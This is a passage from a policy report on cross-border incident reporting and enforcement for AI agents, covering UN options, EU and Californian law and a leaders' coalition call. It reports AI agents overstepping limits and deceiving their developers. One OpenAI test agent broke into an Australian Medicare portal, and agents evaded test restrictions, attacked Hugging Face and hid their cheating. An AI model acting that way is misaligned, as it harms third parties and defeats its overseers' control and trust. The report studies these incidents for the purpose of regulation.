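A body outside the UN could start with a few willing countries and hire specialists on its own terms. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues proposes a technical body of this kind. It could inspect most of what matters if the United States and China both joined, but very little if they stayed out. Even with both as members, other countries might see it as a club that keeps the best agents for itself. A body can also have its own governance and still be tied to the UN. The IAEA has its own statute, board and budget and is not one of the UN's specialised agencies, but it reports to the General Assembly and can go to the Security Council.

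Linked national institutes already exist, with trained staff, some access to developers and experience of running the same test in several countries. However, they lack legal powers over companies, and most UN members have no institute at all. The United States takes part but China does not, which is a serious gap. Researchers from Chinese universities and companies did work with colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on the Singapore document, so technical cooperation is possible without an agreement between governments. The institutes can also refine their methods now, before any treaty requires them, while a new agency would spend its first years setting up offices and negotiating its budget.

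The institutes are the best place to develop and run tests of agents, ideally with a legal right of access in the countries where the developers are. Any limits on the largest AI projects will need American and Chinese inspectors, or a small technical body that both governments trust. The UN is a poor candidate for either job at present. It is better suited to auditing governments, as ICAO does, once there are agreed standards, and to passing on test results to countries that cannot produce their own. It could begin by surveying which authority in each country may enter an AI developer's premises and how many people there know how to test an agent, a number that is probably close to zero in most countries.

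## Reporting incidents across borders

Tests and audits happen on a schedule, but an agent can go wrong at any time. Someone then has to tell the people affected and warn others who run similar agents or systems. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, and the company took 83 days to tell the government.

### What a reporting system has to settle

A reporting system has to define an incident broadly enough to include an agent reserving all twelve rooms of a guest house in Lisbon. It should also cover near misses, such as an agent that tried to book the twelve rooms but had its card declined, because they reveal the same weakness with less harm.

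The system also needs rules on who must report. Both the guest house and the developer should have to, because the guest house can see the damage but not the cause, and the developer has the logs but may not know that anyone was harmed. Ideally, they would report to a national office that answers at any hour. The deadline usually runs from when the reporter learns of the incident, and the reporter can send a short notice first and a full account later. Someone other than the developer then has to investigate, and someone has to warn other hotels and developers.

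Aviation has international rules on most of these questions, in an annex to the Chicago Convention. An accident involves death, serious injury, major damage or a missing aircraft, and a serious incident is one that very nearly became an accident. The country where either occurs investigates it to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame. That country must promptly notify the countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and the country of the airline that flew it, and they may send their own experts. A preliminary report is due within 30 days and a final one within a year if possible.

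The aviation industry learned the value of reporting near misses from a fatal crash. In 1974 a United Airlines crew descended too early while approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, and narrowly missed a ridge. United warned its own pilots, but six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the ridge, killing all 92 people on board. NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American aviation since 1976. It removes names from the reports, and pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty.

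Incident reporting is faster in cybersecurity. Most countries have a national response team that takes reports, helps the victim and warns others, usually holding back technical details until the owner has fixed the weakness. The EU's NIS2 directive requires operators of important services to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within a month. If an incident affects other EU countries, the authorities must inform them.

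Incidents involving AI agents need both models, because fixing the vulnerability an agent exploited takes hours or days, while finding out why the agent exploited it may take months. Aviation's rule that the country where a plane crashes leads the investigation transfers badly to AI agents, because the evidence may not be in the country where the incident happened. A crashed plane's wreckage is there, but the records of an Australian break-in were on OpenAI's systems.

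### The Medicare breach

The agent's task in an internal OpenAI test was to research public medical spending. It lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages. After failing to get non-public data from a health institute, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. It found a way to run commands on the server without a password. It then read parts of internal program files, listed other files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

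This happened on 18 June in California, when it was already 19 June in Australia. The table uses Australian time.

| Date | What happened | Duty that could have changed the course | What a UN body could have done that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | Monitoring agents while they run | Nothing, because nobody had noticed |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI has recorded the breach | Notifying Australia within 72 hours, by 15 August | Nothing, because OpenAI had told no one in government |
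| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox for tips from the public | Notifying a named national office | Given OpenAI the right contact, if the UN had a service for companies |
| 11 September | Staff find the email after almost 36 hours | Passing AI incidents on at once | Nothing without a request from Australia |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the weakness, tell the national cyber agency and take the portal offline | Warning others who use similar software | Passed on a warning, if Australia had sent one |
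| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | Informing them with the cyber agency | Nothing without a request from Australia |
| 24 September | The prime minister's disclosure in New York becomes news in Australia | None | Discussed it at the Security Council's AI meeting, held on 23 September in New York |

Of the 83 days, 54 had passed by the date OpenAI is known to have recorded the breach. A reporting deadline would not have shortened that period, since a company cannot report a breach it has not noticed, but a deadline could have removed most of the remaining 29 days. To shorten the first period, a law would have to require developers to monitor their agents closely enough to notice a break-in. The portal stayed open to the same attack for 88 days, during which a human hacker could also have exploited it.

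OpenAI attributed its delay after discovering the breach to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told a parliamentary inquiry that it was better to inform people even with partial information. He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email, Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports. The deputy prime minister had met Sam Altman about a week before the email arrived, according to *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack* on HeadTopics, a news aggregator. If so, the company missed an easy opportunity to disclose the breach, though Altman may not have known about it.

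The Australian government was slow too. Its staff rated the impact as "low", and the prime minister's office heard nothing for nine days. Information Age also quotes a security official who planned to ask OpenAI to agree that neither side would publish anything without the other's consent. Services Australia, which runs the portal, had reported 117 of 165 notifiable data breaches at least 50 days after learning of them, according to an audit covered in iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. The agency had a legal duty to assess suspected breaches within 30 days, so a legal deadline evidently isn't enough to ensure prompt reporting.

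### The Hugging Face timeline

| Date | What happened | Duty that could have changed the course | What a UN body could have done that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| May to July | OpenAI's agents get around restrictions in tests | Reporting near misses, if OpenAI had noticed them | Raised a report at the Global Dialogue on 6–7 July, if one had existed |
| 11–13 July | The agents attack Hugging Face | Monitoring agents while they run | Nothing, because no UN body knew |
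| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | Requiring developers to check their logs against it | Passed the warning to national response teams |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were responsible | Sending governments and other developers an early technical warning | Asked OpenAI for records, without any right to them |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish full reports | A deadline for a preliminary report | Started a Scientific Panel analysis of the published evidence |
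| 21 September | The Scientific Panel publishes its brief | None | Published sooner, with earlier access to the evidence |

Hugging Face noticed the attack and told the public within five days of its start. OpenAI could then look for the cause in its own systems. In the Medicare case the victim noticed nothing, so detection depended on the developer. An incident office could match reports from victims and developers, and ask every major developer to search its logs after an unexplained attack.

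Under aviation's 30-day limit, counted from 20 July, a preliminary report would have been due on 19 August, only a week before the full reports came out. Earlier detection would have helped more than this deadline. The Medicare breach happened 22 days before the attack on Hugging Face began. If OpenAI had noticed the breach that day and stopped similar tests, it might have prevented the attack.

### The reporting duties that exist

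The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Act's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets deadlines for these reports. They range from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health or property. The code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

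| Rule | What triggers a report | Who receives it | Deadline | Would it have covered the Medicare breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code, most capable models | Death, or serious harm to health, property, the environment, infrastructure or fundamental rights; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the code | Doubtful |
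| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | The harms listed in the Act | National authority where the incident happened | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure | No |
| California's SB 53 | Certain incidents that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows increased catastrophic risk | California Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Almost certainly not |
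| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Safety incidents involving frontier models | New York State | 72 hours | Probably not |
| OECD common format | Actual harm, or a hazard that could plausibly cause it | No set recipient | None | It could describe the breach but not require a report |
| Australia's ransomware rule | Payment of a ransom | Home Affairs department and national cyber agency | 72 hours | No, because nobody paid a ransom |
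| Australia's planned AI law | To be defined | Australian government | "Rapidly", with no number yet | Probably |

Of the rules now in force, the EU's come closest. If the breach counted as serious, the code's five-day limit for reporting it would have run out on 17 August. But the agent read statistics and program files, which may not have been serious enough. The Act also applies to models on the EU market, and this one was internal. Any report would have gone to EU authorities, and the Act does not require them to inform the Australian government.

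SB 53 sets its threshold far higher. The law defines "catastrophic" as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, and nobody was hurt. A better argument for applying it to the Hugging Face attack is that the agents concealed their cheating from OpenAI. If the law applied, a report was due by 4 August. The law lets California pass reports to the federal government but does not mention foreign governments.

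The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published a common format for reporting AI incidents in 2025. It has 29 fields, seven of them compulsory for anyone who uses it, including what happened, how severe it was and who was harmed. If Australia and Kenya both used it, they could tell whether they had seen the same failure, but they would still need a law to make developers fill it in.

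Australia had proposed a duty to report "rogue" incidents before the breach became public, according to cmwlsn's note *AI companies would need to report 'rogue' incidents under proposed laws* (2026). In November the government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the breach. One is to consider "mandatory, time-bound" reporting of misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The government plans to introduce a bill in 2027, with a new regulator and penalties. It has not yet said which companies or models the duty would cover, according to the law firm Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026).

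Britain also has no mandatory reporting of incidents and near misses, a gap that a House of Commons committee listed among ten weaknesses in British safeguards, according to Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

### Why companies keep quiet

A company that reports a break-in by its own agent may be giving evidence to a prosecutor or to the victim's lawyers. Companies also want to keep details of unreleased models from their rivals and to protect their reputations. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* reports that OpenAI officials knew for weeks that agents had taken over a dormant German wiki but kept it quiet while they dealt with the fallout from Hugging Face. The company later said the episode was not a security incident, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose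 AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. A developer that writes its own definition of an incident can always find a reason like this not to report one.

On 16 September OpenAI introduced its own disclosure rules. It aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, including those that may require notifying an outside party, have no fixed deadline, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. The Medicare breach would probably have counted as complex, so the rules set no deadline for the kind of case where outsiders most need a warning. OpenAI also published six cases that day, and the discovery dates in Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* imply delays of 38 to 114 days for some of them.

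Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI have, like OpenAI, disclosed incidents months late, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. Each company may have learned from its own failures, as United Airlines did in 1974, while the others remained at risk of repeating them.

A reporting law has to make hiding a breach more expensive than reporting it. Suppose news of a breach would cost a company $10 million in lawsuits and lost customers, and a hidden breach has a one-in-ten chance of being discovered. Reporting costs $10 million for certain, while silence costs $1 million on average. A fine for concealment would have to exceed $90 million to make reporting cheaper. If legal protection cut the cost of reporting to $4 million, a fine above $30 million would be enough. If the chance of discovery instead rose to one in two, a fine above $10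 million would be enough without that protection. These figures are invented, but they suggest that better detection can encourage reporting as much as very large penalties can.

Australia is considering legal protection for AI companies that report incidents, as well as better detection. Its "limited use" rules already restrict what agencies may do with information that companies share about cyber incidents. The final report of a parliamentary committee recommends extending this protection, so that regulators could not base penalties on what AI companies must disclose about possible unauthorised activity. Regulators could still investigate independently, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026). But the developer may hold nearly all the evidence, so an early report could shield a careless company from punishment despite this exception.

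To improve detection, the committee had earlier recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). Employees could also report incidents if the law protected them. The British committee heard that contracts and financial pressure can discourage employees from raising concerns.

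The Australian review also suggested exploring a criminal offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher quoted by Bot Mutiny, supports criminal liability for company heads because their firms are too rich for fines to deter them. The threat of prosecution might make developers more careful, but it might also lead their lawyers to delay incident reports. Aviation reduces this conflict by keeping safety investigations separate from decisions about blame. Australia could do the same by having one office receive reports and another prosecute.

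### An incident desk at the UN

The General Assembly could create an office for AI incidents without American consent, as it did with the Scientific Panel. Victims and governments could report to it from the first day, and so could American companies unless their government stopped them. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents, and Kwon said the company would support mandatory reporting in Australia. OpenAI might welcome a single place to send such notices, but its support for mandatory reporting in Australia does not commit it to cooperating with the UN.

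The World Health Organization, a UN agency, shows how such an office could work when a government is reluctant to report. Under rules that governments revised in 2005, it can use news reports and other unofficial sources about an outbreak and ask the country concerned to verify them. The country must give a first reply within 24 hours. A UN incident desk could send the US government a similar request after an attack that seemed to come from an American developer. The US government might not answer, but other countries would at least know about the attack.

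Nuclear safety offers a precedent for going further. In April 1986 the Soviet Union did not announce the Chernobyl accident until Swedish monitors had detected the radiation. Five months later, governments opened for signature a treaty that requires states to notify other countries, directly or through the IAEA, of nuclear accidents that could affect them. The United States and the Soviet Union both joined the treaty, which set no limit on reactors or weapons. This suggests that a government can accept a duty to warn without accepting wider rules. The United States' agreement to an incident channel with China suggests the same, although that channel serves only two countries.

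Keeping sensitive details secret would be the hardest problem. In an email on 10 September, OpenAI described an open security hole in an Australian government server. Sending that description to 193 governments, some of which employ hackers, would have made matters worse. The desk should therefore keep technical details out of its records. It could confirm the time of a notice, connect the developer with the right office in the affected country, and later publish anonymised patterns for the Scientific Panel to study. The UN already has a directory of contact points for serious cyber incidents, launched in 2024, but it connects governments with one another, not with companies.

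In the Medicare case, such a desk could have saved most of the five and a half days between OpenAI's email and the call to Australia's cyber agency. It could not have made OpenAI write in August, because that would have required a law in a country with power over the company. The UN can run the desk without the United States, but it would receive far fewer reports unless the law required American developers to report incidents. If a dozen countries passed laws like the one Australia plans, each would hear about incidents on its own territory, and the desk could pass the warnings to the other 181 UN members.

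## Enforcing rules through the European Union and American states

A government can punish a company only if it has power over something the company wants to keep, such as its offices, money or customers. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in California, and the European Union has about 450 million consumers. The UN has no comparable power over developers, so the officials who demanded answers from the companies after the attacks of summer 2026 were in California, Washington and Brussels.

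### How one market's rules reach another

Suppose the EU adopted Portugal's rule that an AI agent must ask before it pays, and the developer of the travel agent earned €1 billion a year outside Europe. The developer could add the approval step for everyone or only for Europeans. If the step reduced sales outside Europe by 1%, adding it worldwide would cost €10 million a year. If a separate European version cost €15 million a year to maintain, selling one product everywhere would be cheaper, and the woman in Nairobi would get a protection that Kenyan law does not require. But if the step reduced those sales by 3%, or €30 million, she would probably get the version without it.

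The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way companies come to follow EU rules worldwide. The effect requires a large market, officials who can enforce strict rules, customers who cannot easily move elsewhere, and a product that is expensive to make in different versions. Apple put a USB-C port on new iPhones worldwide after the EU required one, because making two kinds of phone would have been costly. But it initially opened the iPhone to rival app stores only in the EU, since software can check where a customer lives.

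An approval step is also just a software setting, so developers might well follow Portugal's rule only in Europe. Rules on training, security and internal testing will probably spread further, because a developer usually trains a model once for all its markets and would gain little from securing its test agents only for Europeans.

Other governments can pass similar laws. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) notes that South Korea and Vietnam also regulate AI as a matter of product safety, as would proposed laws in Canada and Brazil. Such laws can apply to local companies that sell nothing in Europe.

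### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act applies to companies that offer a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever they are based. Since August 2025 they have had to document new models, tell businesses that build on a model what it can and cannot do, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training material. They have until August 2027 to meet these requirements for models that were already on sale by August 2025.

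Developers of models that pose a systemic risk must also try to make the models misbehave in tests, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from attackers and report serious incidents. Publishing a model's weights does not exempt them, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties through its AI Office. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and restrict access to the European market, as Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million, or about eleven days' sales. A large developer could pay that and carry on, so losing access to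 the European market is probably the greater threat.

The Act has no separate category for agents. In *Systemic Risks Associated with Agentic AI*, Bellogín, Giudici and colleagues (2025) argue that the Act "only partially addresses" the dangers agents pose, and want continuous oversight instead of rules for a fixed product. The Lisbon case supports their argument. The Act covers the model the booking agent runs on, but it requires human oversight only of "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure but not in holiday bookings. Users can also connect new tools to an agent after its developer has assessed it.

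The EU has postponed even the high-risk duties. Most were due in August 2026 but will now start in December 2027, or in August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. A document from the Council of the EU shows that the original proposal tied their start date to the availability of technical standards and guidance, some of which were badly delayed. The EU found it easier to ban a product outright. A ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to 7% of turnover or €35 million, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

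None of this would compensate the guest house owner, because fines under the Act go to public funds. New EU rules on product liability treat software as a product from 9 December 2026, but they cover injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data, not a month of lost bookings.

### The Commission's first cases

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to the 24th, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the 29th. Mätzler is more likely to be right, since he represents developers in the EU and saw the process firsthand. Some requests concerned security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. Arab48 reports that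 the recipients included Chinese companies.

The AI Act has its own scientific panel of 60 experts, separate from the UN's. Yoshua Bengio sits on both. The European Commission says the EU panel held a special meeting about loss of control on 9 October. Unlike the UN's scientists, the EU panel can issue an alert about a model by a simple majority vote of its members. The Commission can respond by demanding documents, evaluating the model and requesting changes, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

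A few days later, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had judged these insufficient, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). On 6 November the office asked how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some incidents from the press. *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (ECO, 2026) reported that she also said companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

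OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. The Commission plans to open formal proceedings in December or January, according to unnamed sources cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had asked for information. It has not yet fined either company.

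The Commission may have trouble proving that the Act applies. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that a Commission official told reporters the rules would not apply during testing unless a model escaped and affected the EU market. On that reading, the Act would not have covered the Medicare breach if its effects were confined to Australia.

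Bloomberg's sources suggest a broader argument that the incidents could show a failure to assess risks during internal research. This argument would let the Commission act before an agent escaped, but it is harder to reconcile with the exemption. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials of a system, which an accidental escape hardly resembles. The EU's courts may have to decide.

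The AI Office is also small. Its model evaluation unit had 36 staff when its enforcement powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Agence Europe gives a similar figure, with 40 of the office's 140 staff working on AI safety. The office also faces political pressure, since Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

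### California takes OpenAI to court

California acted faster. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September and subpoenaed OpenAI for information at the end of the month. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) said that developers are responsible for preventing cyberattacks during testing as well as after release. In November Bonta sued OpenAI, arguing that its lack of safeguards had led to the attack, according to CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026).

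Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that California's lawsuit accuses OpenAI of deceptive safety claims and calls it a "public nuisance". A public nuisance is conduct that harms the community at large, and a California court can order whoever is responsible to remedy it. The court could therefore order OpenAI to change how it tests agents. Unlike the AI Act, public nuisance law has no exemption for AI research. But such cases can be slow. Santa Clara County sued paint manufacturers over lead paint in 2000, other counties and cities joined, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019.

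Republican officials are also involved. Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* reports that Iowa's attorney general leads a group from 15 states seeking information from OpenAI, and that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces national consumer law, is investigating the whole industry.

### What the state laws add

California's SB 53 is narrower than the AI Act but clearer about agents used only inside a company. A large developer must publish a safety framework that covers catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. It must also regularly send the state a summary of its assessments of those risks.

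| Law | Which developers | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Start | Agents used only inside a company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | Presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Test models, reduce risks, secure models | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties August 2025; enforcement August 2026 | Disputed |
| California's SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ operations; main duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on new models, protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation | January 2026 | Yes, for catastrophic risk |
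| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Similar to California | Similar to California, with a new state office to supervise | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027 | Largely as in California |

SB 53 makes a company's voluntary framework partly enforceable, because the state can penalise a developer that does not follow it. The state does not set the safety level, and the developer can still weaken the framework, as Anthropic did in February, but it must publish any important change and the reasons for it within 30 days. A million-dollar penalty is also small for a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, which takes in that much in less than half an hour.

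California has also tried to improve outside checks on AI. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and given developers with a certificate a defence against some lawsuits. AB 1405, as introduced, would have created a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that Governor Gavin Newsom had recently signed two bills, which are probably these. The measures would affect internal agents only if the certifiers or auditors examined those agents. Newsom also ordered research into a "kill switch" for rogue agents.

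Illinois has taken up its own frontier AI measure, SB 315. In Utah, a Republican bill would have required safety plans and incident reports from developers above the same 10²⁶ threshold. It cleared a House committee without dissent. The White House then told the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which died there, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

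### Washington's attempts to override the states

The US Congress can override, or preempt, state laws, but it has not done so for AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. After the ban failed, Trump issued an executive order in December 2025 that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws.

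In July 2026 the FTC invited comments on a statement that federal rules already override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the agency has no authority to override state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The group is right that an executive order cannot repeal a state law, but pressure can still lead a state to weaken its own law. Colorado replaced its act with a weaker one in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits by xAI and the Justice Department.

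Congress has considered several versions of preemption. A bipartisan House draft from two lawmakers in June would have blocked state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July the same two lawmakers introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. SB 53 already covers risk transparency and incident reporting but does not require outside audits.

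Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the November midterm elections, which changed the bill's prospects. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic co-author, is rewriting it to override only state laws weaker than the federal one. The Republican co-author has not agreed to the change. When the new Congress meets in January, Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They will be short of the 60 votes usually needed to end debate in the Senate, and well short of the two-thirds in each chamber needed to overcome a veto by Trump. As of December 2026, the state laws still stand, and a federal replacement would need some Republican support.

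The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, says a national law overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, mostly because faster growth would raise tax revenue. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that this estimate rests on the group's own assumptions about how quickly businesses adopt AI. The group's head, Matt Schruers, argues that conflicting rules are hardest on small companies and may drive some services out of a state. Doug Fiefia, who wrote the Utah bill, replies that states can test different approaches for Congress to copy, and that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Keith (2026) reports both views in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

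Schruers has a good point about AI laws in general, since states passed 131 in 2025 by his group's count. His point is weaker for frontier developers. SB 53, the amended RAISE Act, the Utah bill and the FRONTIER Act all use the same 10²⁶ threshold, so a company that complies in California has already done much of the work of complying in New York. A minimum federal standard would protect people in states without a law and leave California free to go further.

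### What a city can do

In October 2026 the New York City Council held a hearing on the risks of AI. A city can use such a hearing to put testimony on the public record and press the state or Congress to act, but the hearing does not give it control over how a developer trains its models. States decide what powers their cities have, and a city would struggle to pay for testers who could assess a frontier model.

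Cities have more power over how people use AI locally. They can refuse to buy agents that keep no logs, and they can regulate local employers. Since 2023, New York City has required independent bias audits of software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote, but enforcement has been poor. The state comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city's consumer department had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while state auditors had found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

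Some cities can also sue. In 2024, more than two years before the EU's ban took effect, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 websites that made fake nude images, and several of the sites later shut down. OpenAI and Anthropic also have their headquarters in San Francisco. But a lawsuit usually follows harm, so it is a poor substitute for a rule on how to test agents safely.

### Whether Sacramento has more hold than the UN

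California has more power over frontier developers than the UN does. Its legislature can impose duties on them, and its attorney general can demand their records and ask a judge to stop what they are doing. The state can therefore ask OpenAI for unpublished information about the Hugging Face attack, while the UN's Scientific Panel had to rely on what the company chose to publish.

But California has little power over companies in China. In principle, SB 53 can apply to a Chinese developer that does business in the state, but a judgment is hard to collect from a company with no offices or assets there. The EU has the same problem. It can send questions to Chinese companies and restrict their access to its market, but it cannot recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Strict rules for American companies alone could also push some customers towards foreign models.

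American companies also have influence in state capitals. In 2024, Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their largest models down completely, after strong opposition from the industry. New York's legislature originally approved penalties of $10 million and $30 million in the RAISE Act, ten times the final amounts. But Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law this year despite the trade association's request for a veto.

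People outside these jurisdictions have little say in the rules. California's 120 legislators answer to about 39 million people, but the agents built there work almost everywhere. The guest house owner in Lisbon can vote for a member of the European Parliament, and Portugal has a seat in the Council of the EU. The woman in Nairobi has no vote in the EU or California. She may benefit from a good rule adopted in either place, but her government has no formal way to object if companies get it weakened.

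## Building a coalition without the two leading powers

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched an appeal at the UN in New York on 21 September 2026 for more control over the most capable AI models. The Scientific Panel published its brief on the Hugging Face attack the same day. The United States and China did not sign the appeal, but 22 leaders did, including President William Ruto of Kenya, which has no frontier developer to regulate.

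### Three requests and no pause

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, published by the President of the Republic of Finland in 2026, is less than a page long. The leaders ask companies for transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks. They ask governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and give countries in every region access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds.

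The Call is not binding and defines no thresholds (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). Testing before release would also miss agents used only inside a company, such as those that attacked Hugging Face. Independent evaluators could cover internal use, but the leaders did not explicitly ask for this.

They did not ask for a pause either, although Dario Amodei had published his essay on slowing down nine days earlier. Støre came closest, saying in his own statement that frontier models must develop at a pace that lets people stay in control. Stubb listed three options and chose cooperation over competing and a third option, which the sources report differently. *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ* (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026) gives it as slowing development down, while the Finnish press release, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*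 (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), gives it as withdrawing.

Leaving out a pause made the Call easier to sign, especially for governments that want their own AI industry. But it also left open what should happen, beyond a meeting, when a model crosses a threshold.

The launch text of the Call lists 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission, because both Finland's president and its prime minister signed. Press reports often say instead that 22 countries launched it. Austria joined almost at once, according to krone.at's *KI-Regulierung*, which probably explains why Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries the next day.

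| Region | Launch countries |
|---|---|
| Europe | Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, Netherlands, Norway, Spain |
| Middle East and Central Asia | Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates |
| Africa | Kenya, South Africa |
| Asia-Pacific | Australia, Singapore |
| Americas | Canada |

More than half of the launch countries are European, and none is in Latin America or South Asia. Of the countries in the guest house case, Kenya and Ireland signed at the launch, but Portugal did not.

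Norwegian experts criticized the Call. Morten Goodwin, a professor of AI, said that Støre's signature does not control what an American company develops. Malcolm Langford, a law professor, described the Call as a promise to want to make rules, not the rules themselves, according to Eriksen (2026), in *Hard kritikk mot Støres KI-opprop*. When an interviewer asked Norway's digital minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, what an appeal changes, he admitted it was a fair question. He said governments had little choice but to use every diplomatic tool they had, since a few companies in a few countries control the research frontier.

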